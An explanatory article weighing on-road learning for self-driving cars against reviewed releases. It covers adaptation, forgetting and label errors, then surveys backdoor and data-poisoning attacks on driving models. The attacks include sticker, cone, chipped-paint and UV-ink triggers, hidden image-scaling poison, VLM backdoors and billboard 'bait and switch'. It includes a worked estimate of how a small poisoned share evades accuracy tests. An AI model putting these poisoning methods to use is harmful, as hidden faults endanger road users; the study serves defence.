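1. It measures how unsure the model is about the objects around it, and how far the car's actual position is from the one the model predicted a moment ago.
2. It changes a few scaling parameters, 0.11% of the total on average, in the direction that reduces both quantities.
3. It limits how far each parameter may move from a running average of its recent values.
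4. It repeats the earlier prediction with the new parameters, and keeps the change only if that prediction now comes closer to the car's actual position. Otherwise it restores the old values.

The average adaptation takes about 20 milliseconds. These are the collision rates for UniAD, one of the six models, which had a rate of 0.29% on the unaltered recordings:

| Disturbance | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
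|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 0.95% | 0.72% |
| Fog | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| Snow | 0.97% | 0.84% |
| Changed brightness | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| Position and heading errors with motion blur | 1.30% | 0.32% |

Adaptation undid about a third of the damage that image noise did to UniAD, but the collision rate was still 2.5 times the original. It undid nearly all the damage from the combined position and blur errors. Fog had hardly affected this model, so there was little to recover.

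The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the fourth step, UniAD's collision rate under noise was 0.96%, slightly worse than with no adaptation at all. When they kept the safeguards but adapted only to improve the position predictions, the planned paths came closer to the recorded ones, but the collision rate rose to 0.99%. Measured by position error, that change would have looked like an improvement.

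All the nuScenes gains come from short periods of learning, because the researchers reset the parameters after each scene, which lasts about 20 seconds. Their results therefore support brief adjustments under bad conditions, with tight limits and a return to the tested model afterwards. They provide little evidence about a car that keeps its changes for months.

### Why learning something new can erase something old

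A car that keeps its changes risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new data. The cause is that each training step takes account only of the examples it currently uses. If those examples are all from a snowy week, the loss on summer roads plays no part in the calculation. For a small step, the effect on the old skill is approximately:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

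Here g_new and g_old are the gradients of the loss on the new and old examples, and η is again the step size. The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the same step improves both skills, but if it is negative, learning the new skill damages the old one.

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained with a step size of 0.01, and its loss gradients are g_new = (3, 1) on the new examples and g_old = (−2, 1) on the old ones. One step on the new examples lowers their loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.10. The same step raises the loss on the old examples by about 0.05, because g_old · g_new = −6 + 1 = −5. Such rises can build up over thousands of steps.

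Engineers can protect the old skill by removing the part of the step that conflicts with it, a technique called gradient projection. In this example the remaining direction is (1, 2). The old loss stays level, because −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0, but the new loss falls by only 0.01 × (3 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 0.05, half as much as it would without the protection. A network with millions of parameters has more directions in which it can change without harming old skills, but its skills share many of those parameters, and a developer can calculate g_old only for skills it has chosen to store examples of.

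Two other common protections involve the same trade-off. Replay mixes stored old examples with the new ones, and its success depends on how well the stored examples represent what the model must retain. Adapter methods train a small added component and leave the original parameters unchanged, which limits how much the model can learn. Even an adapter can cause forgetting, because its output changes how the original network processes every image.

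Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured what vision-language models lose when they are trained on driving data. These models answer questions about images, and developers increasingly adapt them for driving. The researchers collected 1,000 images of rare road scenes and asked each model to name the important objects, before and after the training. The published driving models they tested kept between 30% and 74% of the original models' ability to name these objects. RecogDrive-8B, the best of them, scored 45.5 on traffic questions, compared with 42.4 for the general model it was built from, but its score for noticing unusual objects fell from 55.2 to 41.3. In one scene it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path.

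The researchers' remedy keeps the original model frozen and selects among several small expert components. On a smaller model, it raised the score for traffic questions from 28.7 to 41.0, but the model still lost 21% of its ability to spot unusual objects. Another language model graded all these answers, so the scores measure what a system can put into words, not how a car would drive.

Forgetting also affects models that predict where other road users will go. In *H2C* (2025), a model with no protection against forgetting was trained on traffic datasets one after another. Its miss rate on the first dataset rose by 28.76% after it had learned new ones.

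### Does updating a good driving model make it drive better?

These experiments measure what a model loses, but a developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether the car drives better overall. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built the ContinualDrive benchmark to answer that question. They trained two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive a list of surrounding objects and choose a path. Each planner learned from seven groups of recorded traffic scenes in sequence, and they compared every result with the original planner.

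They tried four ways of updating: changing all the parameters, training adapters alone, training adapters with replay, and training adapters with gradient projection. They ran each method on both planners, twice with the groups in one order and once in reverse, for a total of 24 runs. The main test was a set of 20-second closed-loop simulations, in which the planner controlled the car. They also ran open-loop tests, in which they compared the planned path with the recorded one without letting the planner control the car.

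The table gives the closed-loop scores for the first run of each method, where higher is better:

| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no update | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All parameters updated | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters alone | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

None of the 24 runs measurably improved on its starting model. The two tiny gains for Diffusion Planner were well within the uncertainty, and they vanished when the researchers repeated the test on more than ten times as many scenarios. In that larger test, the starting model scored 0.851, compared with 0.820 for the model updated with replay and 0.829 for the one updated with projection. Across the twelve PlanTF runs, updating the planner turned 146 passes into failures and only 56 failures into passes.

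In all twelve PlanTF runs, the updated planner drove worse in simulation than the starting model, but in six of them its paths were closer to the recorded ones. A company that approved updates using this open-loop comparison would have released six worse models.

Forgetting explains only part of this damage. Training made PlanTF drive worse even in the kind of scene it had just trained on. Its score on each group had already fallen by an average of 0.130 immediately after training on that group, and changed by only another 0.007 by the end. For Diffusion Planner, most of the damage in the adapter runs came from a single group, labelled "stationary". When that group came last, training adapters on it alone increased the average path error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres. When it came earlier, the next update largely repaired the damage. A developer testing only the final version would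 miss such a temporary collapse, but a car learning on the road would have been driving with the damaged model until the next update.

Li and colleagues also trained on all seven groups mixed together, which is closer to how a company would retrain on all its data. This raised PlanTF's score from 0.258 to 0.480 when all parameters changed, and Diffusion Planner's from 0.318 to 0.822 with adapters. Mixing the data avoided much of the harm, but neither planner exceeded its starting score.

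The benchmark has limits that favour the frozen model. The smaller set of scenarios could reliably detect only score changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 or more, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. In a few runs, a different lightweight training method raised the score by up to 0.022. The researchers say that their training recipe may have contributed to the collapses. Above all, they made their "new" data by regrouping existing recordings without ordering them by time. The roads had not changed, so updating the planners carried a large risk for little possible benefit. Fang and colleagues tested nearly the opposite situation, in which conditions had suddenly become much worse, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two results.

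### When a model learns from its own output

The planners in ContinualDrive at least learned from recordings of expert driving. A car learning without labels has to train on its own predictions, which can create a feedback loop where an error produces training data that reinforces it.

In the earlier example, after one training step on a different sign, the classifier gave the dirty 30 km/h sign a 47% probability of being a stop sign and 41% of being a speed limit. Suppose the car now treats "stop" as the correct label, because it is the most likely answer, and trains on it with the same step size. The probability of stop rises to 68% after one step and 78% after a second, even though the car has received no new information about the sign. The training also raises the score for stop on every other image, so the next doubtful speed-limit sign is more likely to get the wrong label too.

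*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of models that train on their own noisy labels. Errors accumulate, the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, and it may eventually collapse. According to *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), small biases can narrow a model's answers to a few classes even when the classes are nearly balanced in the incoming images. Researchers have tried filtering out doubtful labels, limiting how far the model can move from the original, and periodically restoring some of the original parameters.

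A car's behaviour also determines which situations it records. If it always avoids a difficult left turn, it collects almost no examples of that turn and has little chance of improving at it. Fleet learning has the same problem, but a central developer can notice that left turns are missing from its data and send test drivers to record some.

The check that protects Fang and colleagues' method might weaken for a similar reason. It compares the predicted position with the car's actual position, and these were independent in the nuScenes recordings because a person had driven the car. In a self-driving car, the planner decides where the car goes. If it plans a bad path and the car follows it accurately, the prediction will match the actual position and the check will miss the error. The researchers also present a simulated drive in which the adapted model controlled the car and avoided a collision,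 but one success is not enough to estimate how often the check would fail.

### Honest mistakes in the labels

Human labels break the loop but contain errors of their own. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of street images long used to train and test driving software. At least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Automatic methods failed to detect up to 66% of these errors.

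*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger check, in which experts reviewed samples of the images. They found that the original labels had missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The KITTI figure includes areas that the original annotators had deliberately left unlabelled. When the researchers counted only larger objects whose identity was clear, the missing labels equalled 2.4% of the number of original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even in the broader count, wrong names were rarer than missing objects, at 2.6% in KITTI and 0.1% in Cityscapes. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) checked 97 KITTI images, adding 430 boxes to the original 566 and removing 41. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars, most of them hidden behind something, far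 away or cut off by the edge of the picture.

A missing label can do more harm than simply leaving a gap in the data. If the model correctly detects a half-hidden pedestrian the annotator overlooked, training counts the detection as an error and makes the model less likely to repeat it. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but annotators tend to overlook the same kinds of objects, so the effects of these omissions add up. An attacker would choose false labels whose effects add up as much as possible.

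Labelling errors affect both frozen and learning models, but a developer with a fixed dataset can have people recheck the labels before training. The second Penquitt study used at least 11 annotators per object and reduced the share of missed objects to 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. If a car creates a label, trains on it and discards the image, nobody can recheck that label.

### Small daily changes or rare, reviewed releases?

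The evidence favours rare, reviewed releases for lasting changes to a car's driving model. ContinualDrive shows that a competent team can train a model on genuine driving data and still make it drive worse, and that simple measures may not reveal the decline. A developer can hold back such an update, but a car that adopts each change as it learns will already be driving with it.

Making the changes small helps only if they are also very unlikely to do harm. Suppose a car updates itself every day, with a 0.1% chance each time of acquiring a serious fault. Over a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. Now suppose a developer makes one large update a month, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault, and tests catch nine out of ten of these faults. The yearly chance is then 1 − 0.998^12, or about 2.4%. These probabilities are invented, and a later update might repair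 an earlier fault, but frequent changes need far lower individual risks. The 31% chance would apply to each car separately, so in a fleet of 3,000, about 900 could acquire a serious fault, possibly all different.

The case for temporary changes is stronger. In sudden heavy noise or snow, the frozen model may be the dangerous option, and a new release would come too late to help. The results from Fang and colleagues justify further work on brief adaptation that is strictly limited and then reset, but not yet relying on it in traffic. It left some models with collision rates well above normal and made others worse when a safeguard was missing.

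Fleet learning addresses much of the position paper's argument. It lets a developer respond to new laws, new vehicles and unfamiliar situations, and people can supply the judgement that a car's own reward lacks, as the Austin school district did. Behdin and her co-authors accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people outside the system usually decide when and how it happens, which limits what the program can discover for itself. That outside control may be mostly a disadvantage for a code assistant, but much of the protection for a car comes from people being able to refuse an update.

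Their objection to delay is still valid. Eleven weeks is a long time for thousands of taxis to share a fault around school buses, and a monthly release can't help a car whose camera is misaligned today. But an operator can also reduce the danger by restricting where and when its cars drive. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop its service around schools when children arrive and leave, which would have required no retraining.

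## How can poisoned training data teach a car to misread a traffic sign?

The faults described so far arose by accident, from changed roads, unsuccessful updates or labeling mistakes. Someone who can slip false examples into the training data can choose which fault a model learns. Freezing the model doesn't protect against this, because the damage happens before release. With fleet learning, every car that receives the new version then gets the same fault.

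### Poisoned data and deceptive stickers

A sticker can also fool a model trained on clean data. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, then places it in view of the car's camera. In the earlier expression f_θ(x, m, s, h), poisoning changes the parameters θ, while evasion leaves them unchanged and alters the image x.

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues tested two sign classifiers on images with a small yellow mark. The classifier trained on clean data correctly identified 89.65% of the marked signs, compared with 97.14% of unmarked ones, and its mistakes showed no bias towards any one sign. The other was trained on data in which 5% of the images had such a mark and were labelled "100 km/h". It classified 99.03% of the marked signs as 100 km/h limits.

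An evasion attacker has to design the pattern around the model's existing weaknesses. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets*, one of the earliest papers on backdoors in neural networks, that a poisoner can choose the trigger freely, and so can pick something that nobody will notice. Removing the sticker from a sign ends an evasion attack, but a poisoned model keeps its fault after the trigger is removed, so every car that uses the model can still misread other signs with the same trigger.

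### The attacker's problem in one formula

A poisoner usually cannot set the model's parameters. They can only supply data and let the developer's own training do the rest:

choose P to maximise S(θ_P), where θ_P = argmin_θ Σ_{(x, y) ∈ D ∪ P} L(f_θ(x), y)

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and L is the loss on an image x with label y. The notation argmin_θ means "the parameters that make this sum smallest". The right-hand part of the formula describes ordinary training, in which the developer fits the model to both D and P, unaware that P is poisoned, and gets the parameters θ_P. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the set P whose resulting model best serves the attack, as measured by the score S. This score might be the share of marked stop signs that the model reads as speed limits.

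The attacker must also normally keep P small compared with D and ensure that the trained model still passes the developer's tests. Gu and colleagues expressed the second requirement as a minimum accuracy on validation images that the attacker never sees.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. Solving it exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate set P, so most attackers choose a plausible trigger and rely on ordinary training to teach it to the model. Jiang, Li and colleagues came closer to a real search in *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*. Their trigger was a coloured filter over the car's camera, and they used a briefly trained stand-in network to compare possible colours. Most colours worked, so the search was hardly necessary.

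### Four kinds of poisoning

The simplest poison is a **wrong label** on an unaltered image, like the stop sign labelled "speed limit" in the earlier training example. Reif and colleagues taught a network the same kind of error on a large scale by swapping every priority-road sign in the training data with a give-way sign. The network then read 98.41% of priority-road signs as give way and 99.58% of give-way signs as priority road. A car that relied on it would drive on where it should yield. But even a basic test would probably catch this model, because overall accuracy fell from 97.14% to 84.94%, and results broken down by sign type would have shown accuracy near zero for those two signs.

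A **backdoor** avoids that problem by making the fault appear only when a trigger is present. Extending the three-sign classifier shows why the fault stays hidden. Suppose the model has three more parameters, one for each type of sign, which it adds to the scores only when the image contains a yellow square, and suppose training adjusts only those parameters. An unmarked stop sign then keeps its scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and its 66% probability of stop, whatever values the new parameters take.

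The model now trains on a marked stop sign labeled "speed limit", with a step size of 1. The probability it assigns to "speed limit" for this marked sign rises from 10% to 31% after one step and to 57% after two, while the probability of "stop" falls to 26%. The model has learned a dangerous rule that testing on unmarked images cannot reveal. A real network starts without any parameters reserved for yellow squares, but training can produce something similar. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their poisoned sign detector that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

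An attacker can also use **poisoned images with correct labels**. If the yellow square appears only on genuine speed-limit signs, each of those images still raises the speed-limit score for anything with a square on it. Each image changes the model less than a mislabeled one would, since the step is proportional to 1 − p and the model may already give the right answer a probability of 90%. Enough of them can still teach the same rule. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had demonstrated backdoors without false labels on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Reif and colleagues put a green rectangle on some of the images of one sign type without changing any labels. Marking 10% of that type made the network misread 79.26% of marked signs of every type. Marking 30%, which was less than 1% of the whole training set, raised the figure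 to 93.46%.

A person checking those images would find nothing wrong with the labels but might notice the rectangles. Reif and colleagues therefore hid the rectangles by exploiting the way software shrinks a picture before a network processes it. The simplest method keeps one pixel at regular intervals and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 800 × 800 pixels to 64 × 64 keeps 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%. If someone alters only those pixels, the network receives a different picture from the one an inspector sees at full size.

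The fourth kind of poisoning aims to **ruin accuracy overall**. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* describes this as the traditional form, in which the attacker makes a model unreliable instead of planting one hidden response. An attacker could do this by assigning random labels to a large part of the data. The developer will probably notice, so the likely result is a delayed release and weeks of wasted work. A milder attack could be more troublesome. Unpoisoned updates made the planners in ContinualDrive drive worse, so a developer who sees a somewhat lower score has little reason to suspect sabotage.

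### A worked example with German stop signs

Most of the sign studies use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of images of 43 types of sign. Its standard training set has 39,209 images, including 780 of stop signs. Its test set has 12,630 images, including 270 of stop signs.

An attacker could add a yellow square to half of the stop-sign images in the training set and relabel them as speed-limit signs. This would alter 390 images, only 1.0% of the training set.

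The developer then tests the finished model. None of the 270 stop signs in the test set has a yellow square, so the test never activates the backdoor. Suppose a model trained on clean data would have got 12,269 images right, or 97.14%. The poisoned model had fewer good examples of stop signs to learn from, so it might miss three more of them and score 97.12%. The three extra mistakes are a guess, but the measured effect is similarly small. In the experiment with yellow marks on 5% of the training data, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06 percentage points, or about eight test images.

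A few accidental triggers in the test set would hardly help reveal the poisoning. If one test image in a thousand happened to show a yellow square, and the model misread every such image, accuracy would drop by 0.1 percentage points.

An attacker could instead relabel all 780 stop signs and use no trigger. This would poison 2.0% of the training set, and the model would miss practically every stop sign in the test. Its overall accuracy would still be about 95%, which a hurried developer might accept, but checking accuracy separately for each type of sign would expose the attack. The same check would not detect the backdoor, because a backdoored model reads unmarked stop signs correctly.

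Experiments can test whether 390 images are enough. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues used a trigger made of fluorescent ink and poisoned 1% of this benchmark's training images, drawn from many types of sign. The trained network misread 91.08% of marked test images. On a much smaller Belgian collection, poisoning 1% gave a success rate of only 8.82%, and the attack became reliable only at 5%. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter as well as their share, so a huge dataset may not dilute the poison.

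### BadNets and the first tests outside the computer

Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 images of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. They trained detectors with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The poisoned detectors read 90.3% of the stop signs marked with the square as speed limit signs, along with 94.2% of those marked with the bomb and 93.7% of those marked with the flower.

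Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honestly trained detector and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three poisoned ones. The detector poisoned with the bomb trigger had a larger drop on unmarked speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer should have questioned.

They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. The paper is best known for this physical test, which used one photograph analysed on a computer and did not involve a car.

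The researchers also tested whether a backdoor survives when someone retrains the model for a new task. They retrained a poisoned detector of American signs on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on unmarked Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model derived from a clean detector, so a customer checking its accuracy on those signs would have had no reason to reject it. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean model on the same marked signs.

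The fault survived because this retraining replaced only the last layers of the network and left the trigger-sensitive neurons in the earlier layers unchanged. But the Swedish model made more errors of all kinds instead of the one error the attacker had chosen. The paper's summary mentions a 25% drop in accuracy, but the attacker first had to amplify the signals of the trigger-sensitive neurons to achieve it, which also made the model worse on clean signs.

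Gu's scenario assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, because the developer either pays an outside company to train the model or downloads one from the internet. Later researchers mostly studied what an attacker could achieve by controlling only the training data. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer, 2019) systematically evaluated backdoors on several traffic-sign datasets, whereas Gu and colleagues had used only one. In more recent work, with 5% of the data poisoned, the fluorescent trigger succeeded on about 97% of marked images in each of three collections, from Germany, Belgium and China.

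### Two traffic cones and a wrong turn

A lane detector outputs the positions of the lane boundaries, so a poisoner has to falsify those positions in the training data instead of a class label. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one standing and one lying beside it, at a fixed position near the edge of the neighbouring lane. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the ordinary traffic datasets they inspected.

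In one version of the attack, the researchers added the cones to training images and redrew the annotated lane boundaries to bend the wrong way. In the other, the annotations matched the pictures, and the researchers used image shrinking to hide a road that curved in the opposite direction. The attacker could be a data vendor or annotation company that corrupts a small part of the data without knowing which type of lane detector the customer will train. The second version requires guessing the shrinking method, but only a few are in common use.

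Han and colleagues report a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned. They preferred to measure the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel, which is more relevant to driving. Poisoning 20 of 3,626 training images, or 0.6%, turned the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees when the cones were present, depending on the detector. Clean detectors were off by 1 to 3 degrees on the same pictures. At 23 degrees, a car that followed the prediction for 10 metres would end up 3.9 metres to the side, about the width of a lane.

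The researchers then ran poisoned detectors on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. At a right-hand bend with the cones in place, the ground vehicle detected a left-hand bend, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is much stronger evidence than a photograph because the false output passed through real control software and moved a real machine. Han and colleagues show these drives in pictures and videos but give no success rate for them, so it is uncertain how often the attack would work on the road.

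### Triggers that look like wear, or appear on demand

A passer-by or a road crew may soon remove a bomb sticker from a stop sign, so Jiang and colleagues used chipped paint along the edge of the sign instead. They poisoned 5% of the training data, and the attack worked on 96% to nearly 100% of digital test images.

Paint chips naturally, so people would soon notice a backdoor that responded to every old sign. To prevent this, the researchers added training images with random chips and correct labels, which taught the network to ignore chips that didn't match their trigger pattern. The added images reduced the rate at which random chips set off the backdoor from 81–88% to 0.05% or less. A developer who tests a model on worn signs may therefore miss a backdoor triggered by one particular pattern of wear.

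*FRBAT*, which Wu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses fluorescent ink that is transparent in ordinary light. The ink glows green under an ultraviolet lamp, and the sign looks normal again when the lamp goes off. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't need to know what network the developer will use or how they will train it. Accuracy on clean German signs was unchanged on average across four types of network, though it fell from 97.25% to 95.07% for one of them.

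Outdoors, the attack worked only at short range. The researchers mounted a sign on a tripod on a closed road and used a 120-watt lamp. By day, the trigger worked in at least 90% of attempts at 1 and 2 metres, but beyond that the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night, the success rate at 4 metres ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the angle. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the lamp's beam. An accomplice standing beside the sign might overcome this, but the trials do not show whether a camera on a car 40 metres away would pick up the glow in time to matter. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a misreading at that range would come long after the car should have begun to brake.

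### Poisoning models that plan the drive

Newer driving systems may use a vision-language model that answers questions, or an end-to-end model, a single trained system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. An attacker can then target the plan, the explanation or the response time, without having to swap one sign name for another. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an early case from 2024, BadVLMDriver, in which physical objects such as roadside signs served as triggers for a driving model.

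Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow the car's answers down. They overlaid faint reflections, for example of a bicycle or a bus, on 10% of the training images and put a long irrelevant opening, such as a funny story or a software update announcement, before each correct answer. The aim was to make the model produce these openings whenever an image contained the reflection. The attack worked on 0% to 46% of the test images with a reflection, depending on the model, the object and the text. In one condition, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. These results are weak compared with those of the sign attacks, and the delay would matter only in a car that waits for the complete written answer before it acts.

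*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack triggered by graffiti on a wall combined with a question in another language, such as Chinese instead of English. Neither was supposed to affect the model on its own. With 2.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in an average of 87% of cases for a smaller driving model and 90% for a larger one, with false activations at or near zero. The poisoned models also gave better ordinary answers than the clean ones on most measures, so a developer checking for a drop in quality could have missed the attack.

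This attack is harder to carry out than one might conclude from those numbers, for two reasons. First, someone has to control the language of the question as well as the scenery, and a passer-by with a spray can has no obvious way to do that. Second, although Wang and colleagues call their problem bilevel, their formula has a single level, in which the attacker trains the model on a weighted sum of the normal loss and the attack's own loss. A supplier of data cannot set that weight directly and could only approximate it by supplying more or fewer poisoned examples.

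*BadDreamer* (2026) places the fault further from the driving decision, in a video world model, which predicts what the next few moments will look like so that another component can plan a path through them. An attacker adds a small share of poisoned videos to the data that a developer uses to adapt the model. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, so the planning component does not try to avoid anything. The attacker never changes the recorded driving actions that the planning component learns from, so checking those actions would reveal no errors.

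The trigger can also be the way other vehicles drive. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes an attack in which several vehicles around the target follow a particular combination of paths, which activates a fault planted in the training data of an end-to-end driving model. No single camera image looks unusual. The attack also uses counterexamples, much as Jiang and colleagues did with random paint damage, so that similar but harmless traffic does not trigger the fault.

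### How close the experiments come to a car on the road

The attacks differ greatly in what they ask of the attacker, and few of them got as far as a moving vehicle.

| Study | What the attacker must control | Most realistic test | Result of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The entire training process | One photograph of a real stop sign | Misread with 95% confidence |
| Han and colleagues | Under 3% of the training images and their annotations | Development car and small ground vehicle | Wrong lane direction; ground vehicle left the road |
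| Reif and colleagues | 5% of the training images and labels | Images of real signs with stickers | Misread, but no rate given |
| Jiang and colleagues | 5% of the training data, plus 5% counterexamples | 1,000 photographs of ten real signs with chipped paint | 91.5% to 93.5% misread |
| Wu and colleagues | 5% of the training data, plus an ultraviolet lamp | Real sign on a closed road, by day | At least 90% misread, up to 2 metres |
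| Liu and colleagues | 10% of the training data | Recorded images | 0% to 46% of answers padded |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% to 10% of the training data, plus the language of the question | Recorded driving data | 87% to 90% success on average |

Most of these rates refer to single images, but a car sees a sign many times as it approaches. Suppose it takes 20 pictures, misreads each with a probability of 90%, and brakes if it reads at least three of them as "stop". If the errors were independent, it would fail to brake on 68% of approaches. Real errors are not independent, because the same trigger is in every picture, so the car might misread the sign almost every time from one direction and hardly ever from another. Testers would have to drive past the sign repeatedly to find out how often the car fails to brake.

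A complete car may also have other information to check against the camera's reading of a sign. Waymo's maps could still show a stop line where the camera reports a speed limit, and its validation layer could block a path that breaks a traffic law. The sign studies tested the recognition model alone, so they show how to corrupt one component but not how often the whole car would fail. Poisoning an end-to-end model is more worrying because it can affect the driving plan itself, although a separate check on the finished plan might still catch the error.

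None of these experiments used a production car, and none of the studies documents a production car whose model was poisoned. This is only limited reassurance, because a backdoor does not affect crash statistics until someone shows the car its trigger. If investigators found a yellow square on a stop sign after a crash, they would need the model, and probably its training data, to tell whether the cause was poisoning, an evasion attack or an ordinary mistake.

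## Does learning on the road make poisoning easier?

In most of those experiments, the attacker needed access to a developer's dataset as a supplier, an annotator or an insider. A car that learns from what it sees takes its training data from the street, where anyone can put up a doctored sign. This attack is easier, but it does less damage if the car learns alone, because the resulting faults don't spread to other cars.

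### What an attacker needs in each case

| | Central training on reviewed data | Fleet learning | Online learning in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A data supplier, an annotator or the developer's storage | Something that customers' cars will record, or control of some of the cars | Something that the car will pass repeatedly |
| Corrupted examples | Often 1% to 5% of the training set | Probably a similar share of the clips the developer selects | Perhaps dozens, if they dominate what the car has seen recently |
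| Checks before the fault takes effect | Data review, then tests before release | Tests before each release, and data review if the images reach the developer | Usually none by a person |
| Cars that get the fault | Every car with the release | Every car with the release | Cars that pass the spot often enough |
| Ways to undo it | Return to an earlier release, remove the data, retrain | The same | Reset each car, if it kept a copy of its released parameters |

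The number of examples differs so much because central training dilutes them. Suppose 200 cars each record a doctored stop sign once. In a training set with a million images of signs, they make up 0.02%. If a car learns on its own and its commute passes the doctored sign twice a day, that sign could account for a fifth of all the stop signs the car sees. Many filters for bad data rely on false examples being rare. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption fits continual learning poorly, because an attacker who reaches only one batch in a long series may still corrupt much of that batch.

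Fleet learning mixes any poisoned examples with a large amount of ordinary data, but this dilution can be weaker when the developer deliberately collects unusual scenes. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines active learning, in which a deployed model selects the new images it is least sure about, people label them, and the developer retrains the model on them. The attacker alters some of the incoming images so that the model selects them, and the human labels remain correct. This attack requires access to the current model and to the images before selection, which is more access than someone with a doctored sign has. But a sign that makes many drivers brake unexpectedly might still get into the training set because it looks unusual, just as a new kind of sign would.

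Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a real case of users steering a deployed system. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of those messages came from a command that made Tay repeat a user's words, so learning was only part of the problem. The users needed no access to Microsoft's computers, because anyone could send Tay messages. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no reports of poisoning incidents involving vehicles in the press or in earlier research.

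### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, poisoned a traffic-light classifier by changing only its surroundings. They trained a network to tell green, yellow and red apart in a simulated town with 24 traffic lights. It was right 99.57% of the time there, but only 65.51% in a second town with 37 lights. Retraining it on clean images from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.25%, even when the test images had billboards beside the lights, so the billboards alone did not confuse it.

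The attack has two stages. In the "bait" stage, electronic billboards near some of the lights change in time with the lights while the developer collects images in the second town. The billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The attacker does not touch the lights, and an honest person labels every image with the correct colour. During retraining, the network can lower its loss by using the lamp, the animal or both, since both predict the label. In the "switch" stage, after retraining, the billboards show the cat with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow.

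The table gives the accuracy of the retrained network after the switch:

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Tested at the same lights | Tested at all lights in the town | Tested at all lights, with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 34% | – | 35% |

Poisoning three of the 37 lights caused errors in nearly a quarter of the images taken at those lights. The false association also carried over to lights that had no billboard during retraining, and moving the billboards made little difference. With all 37 lights poisoned, accuracy fell to the level of guessing among three colours. A network that followed only the billboards would have scored close to zero, so the lamps still seem to have had some influence.

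Patel and colleagues also tried other images on the billboards, which worked about as well, reducing accuracy from 99.28% to 64% with 18 lights poisoned. Retraining only the last layers, which hold 21% of the parameters, weakened the attack but did not stop it. Accuracy at those 18 lights was 74%, compared with 62% when they retrained the whole network.

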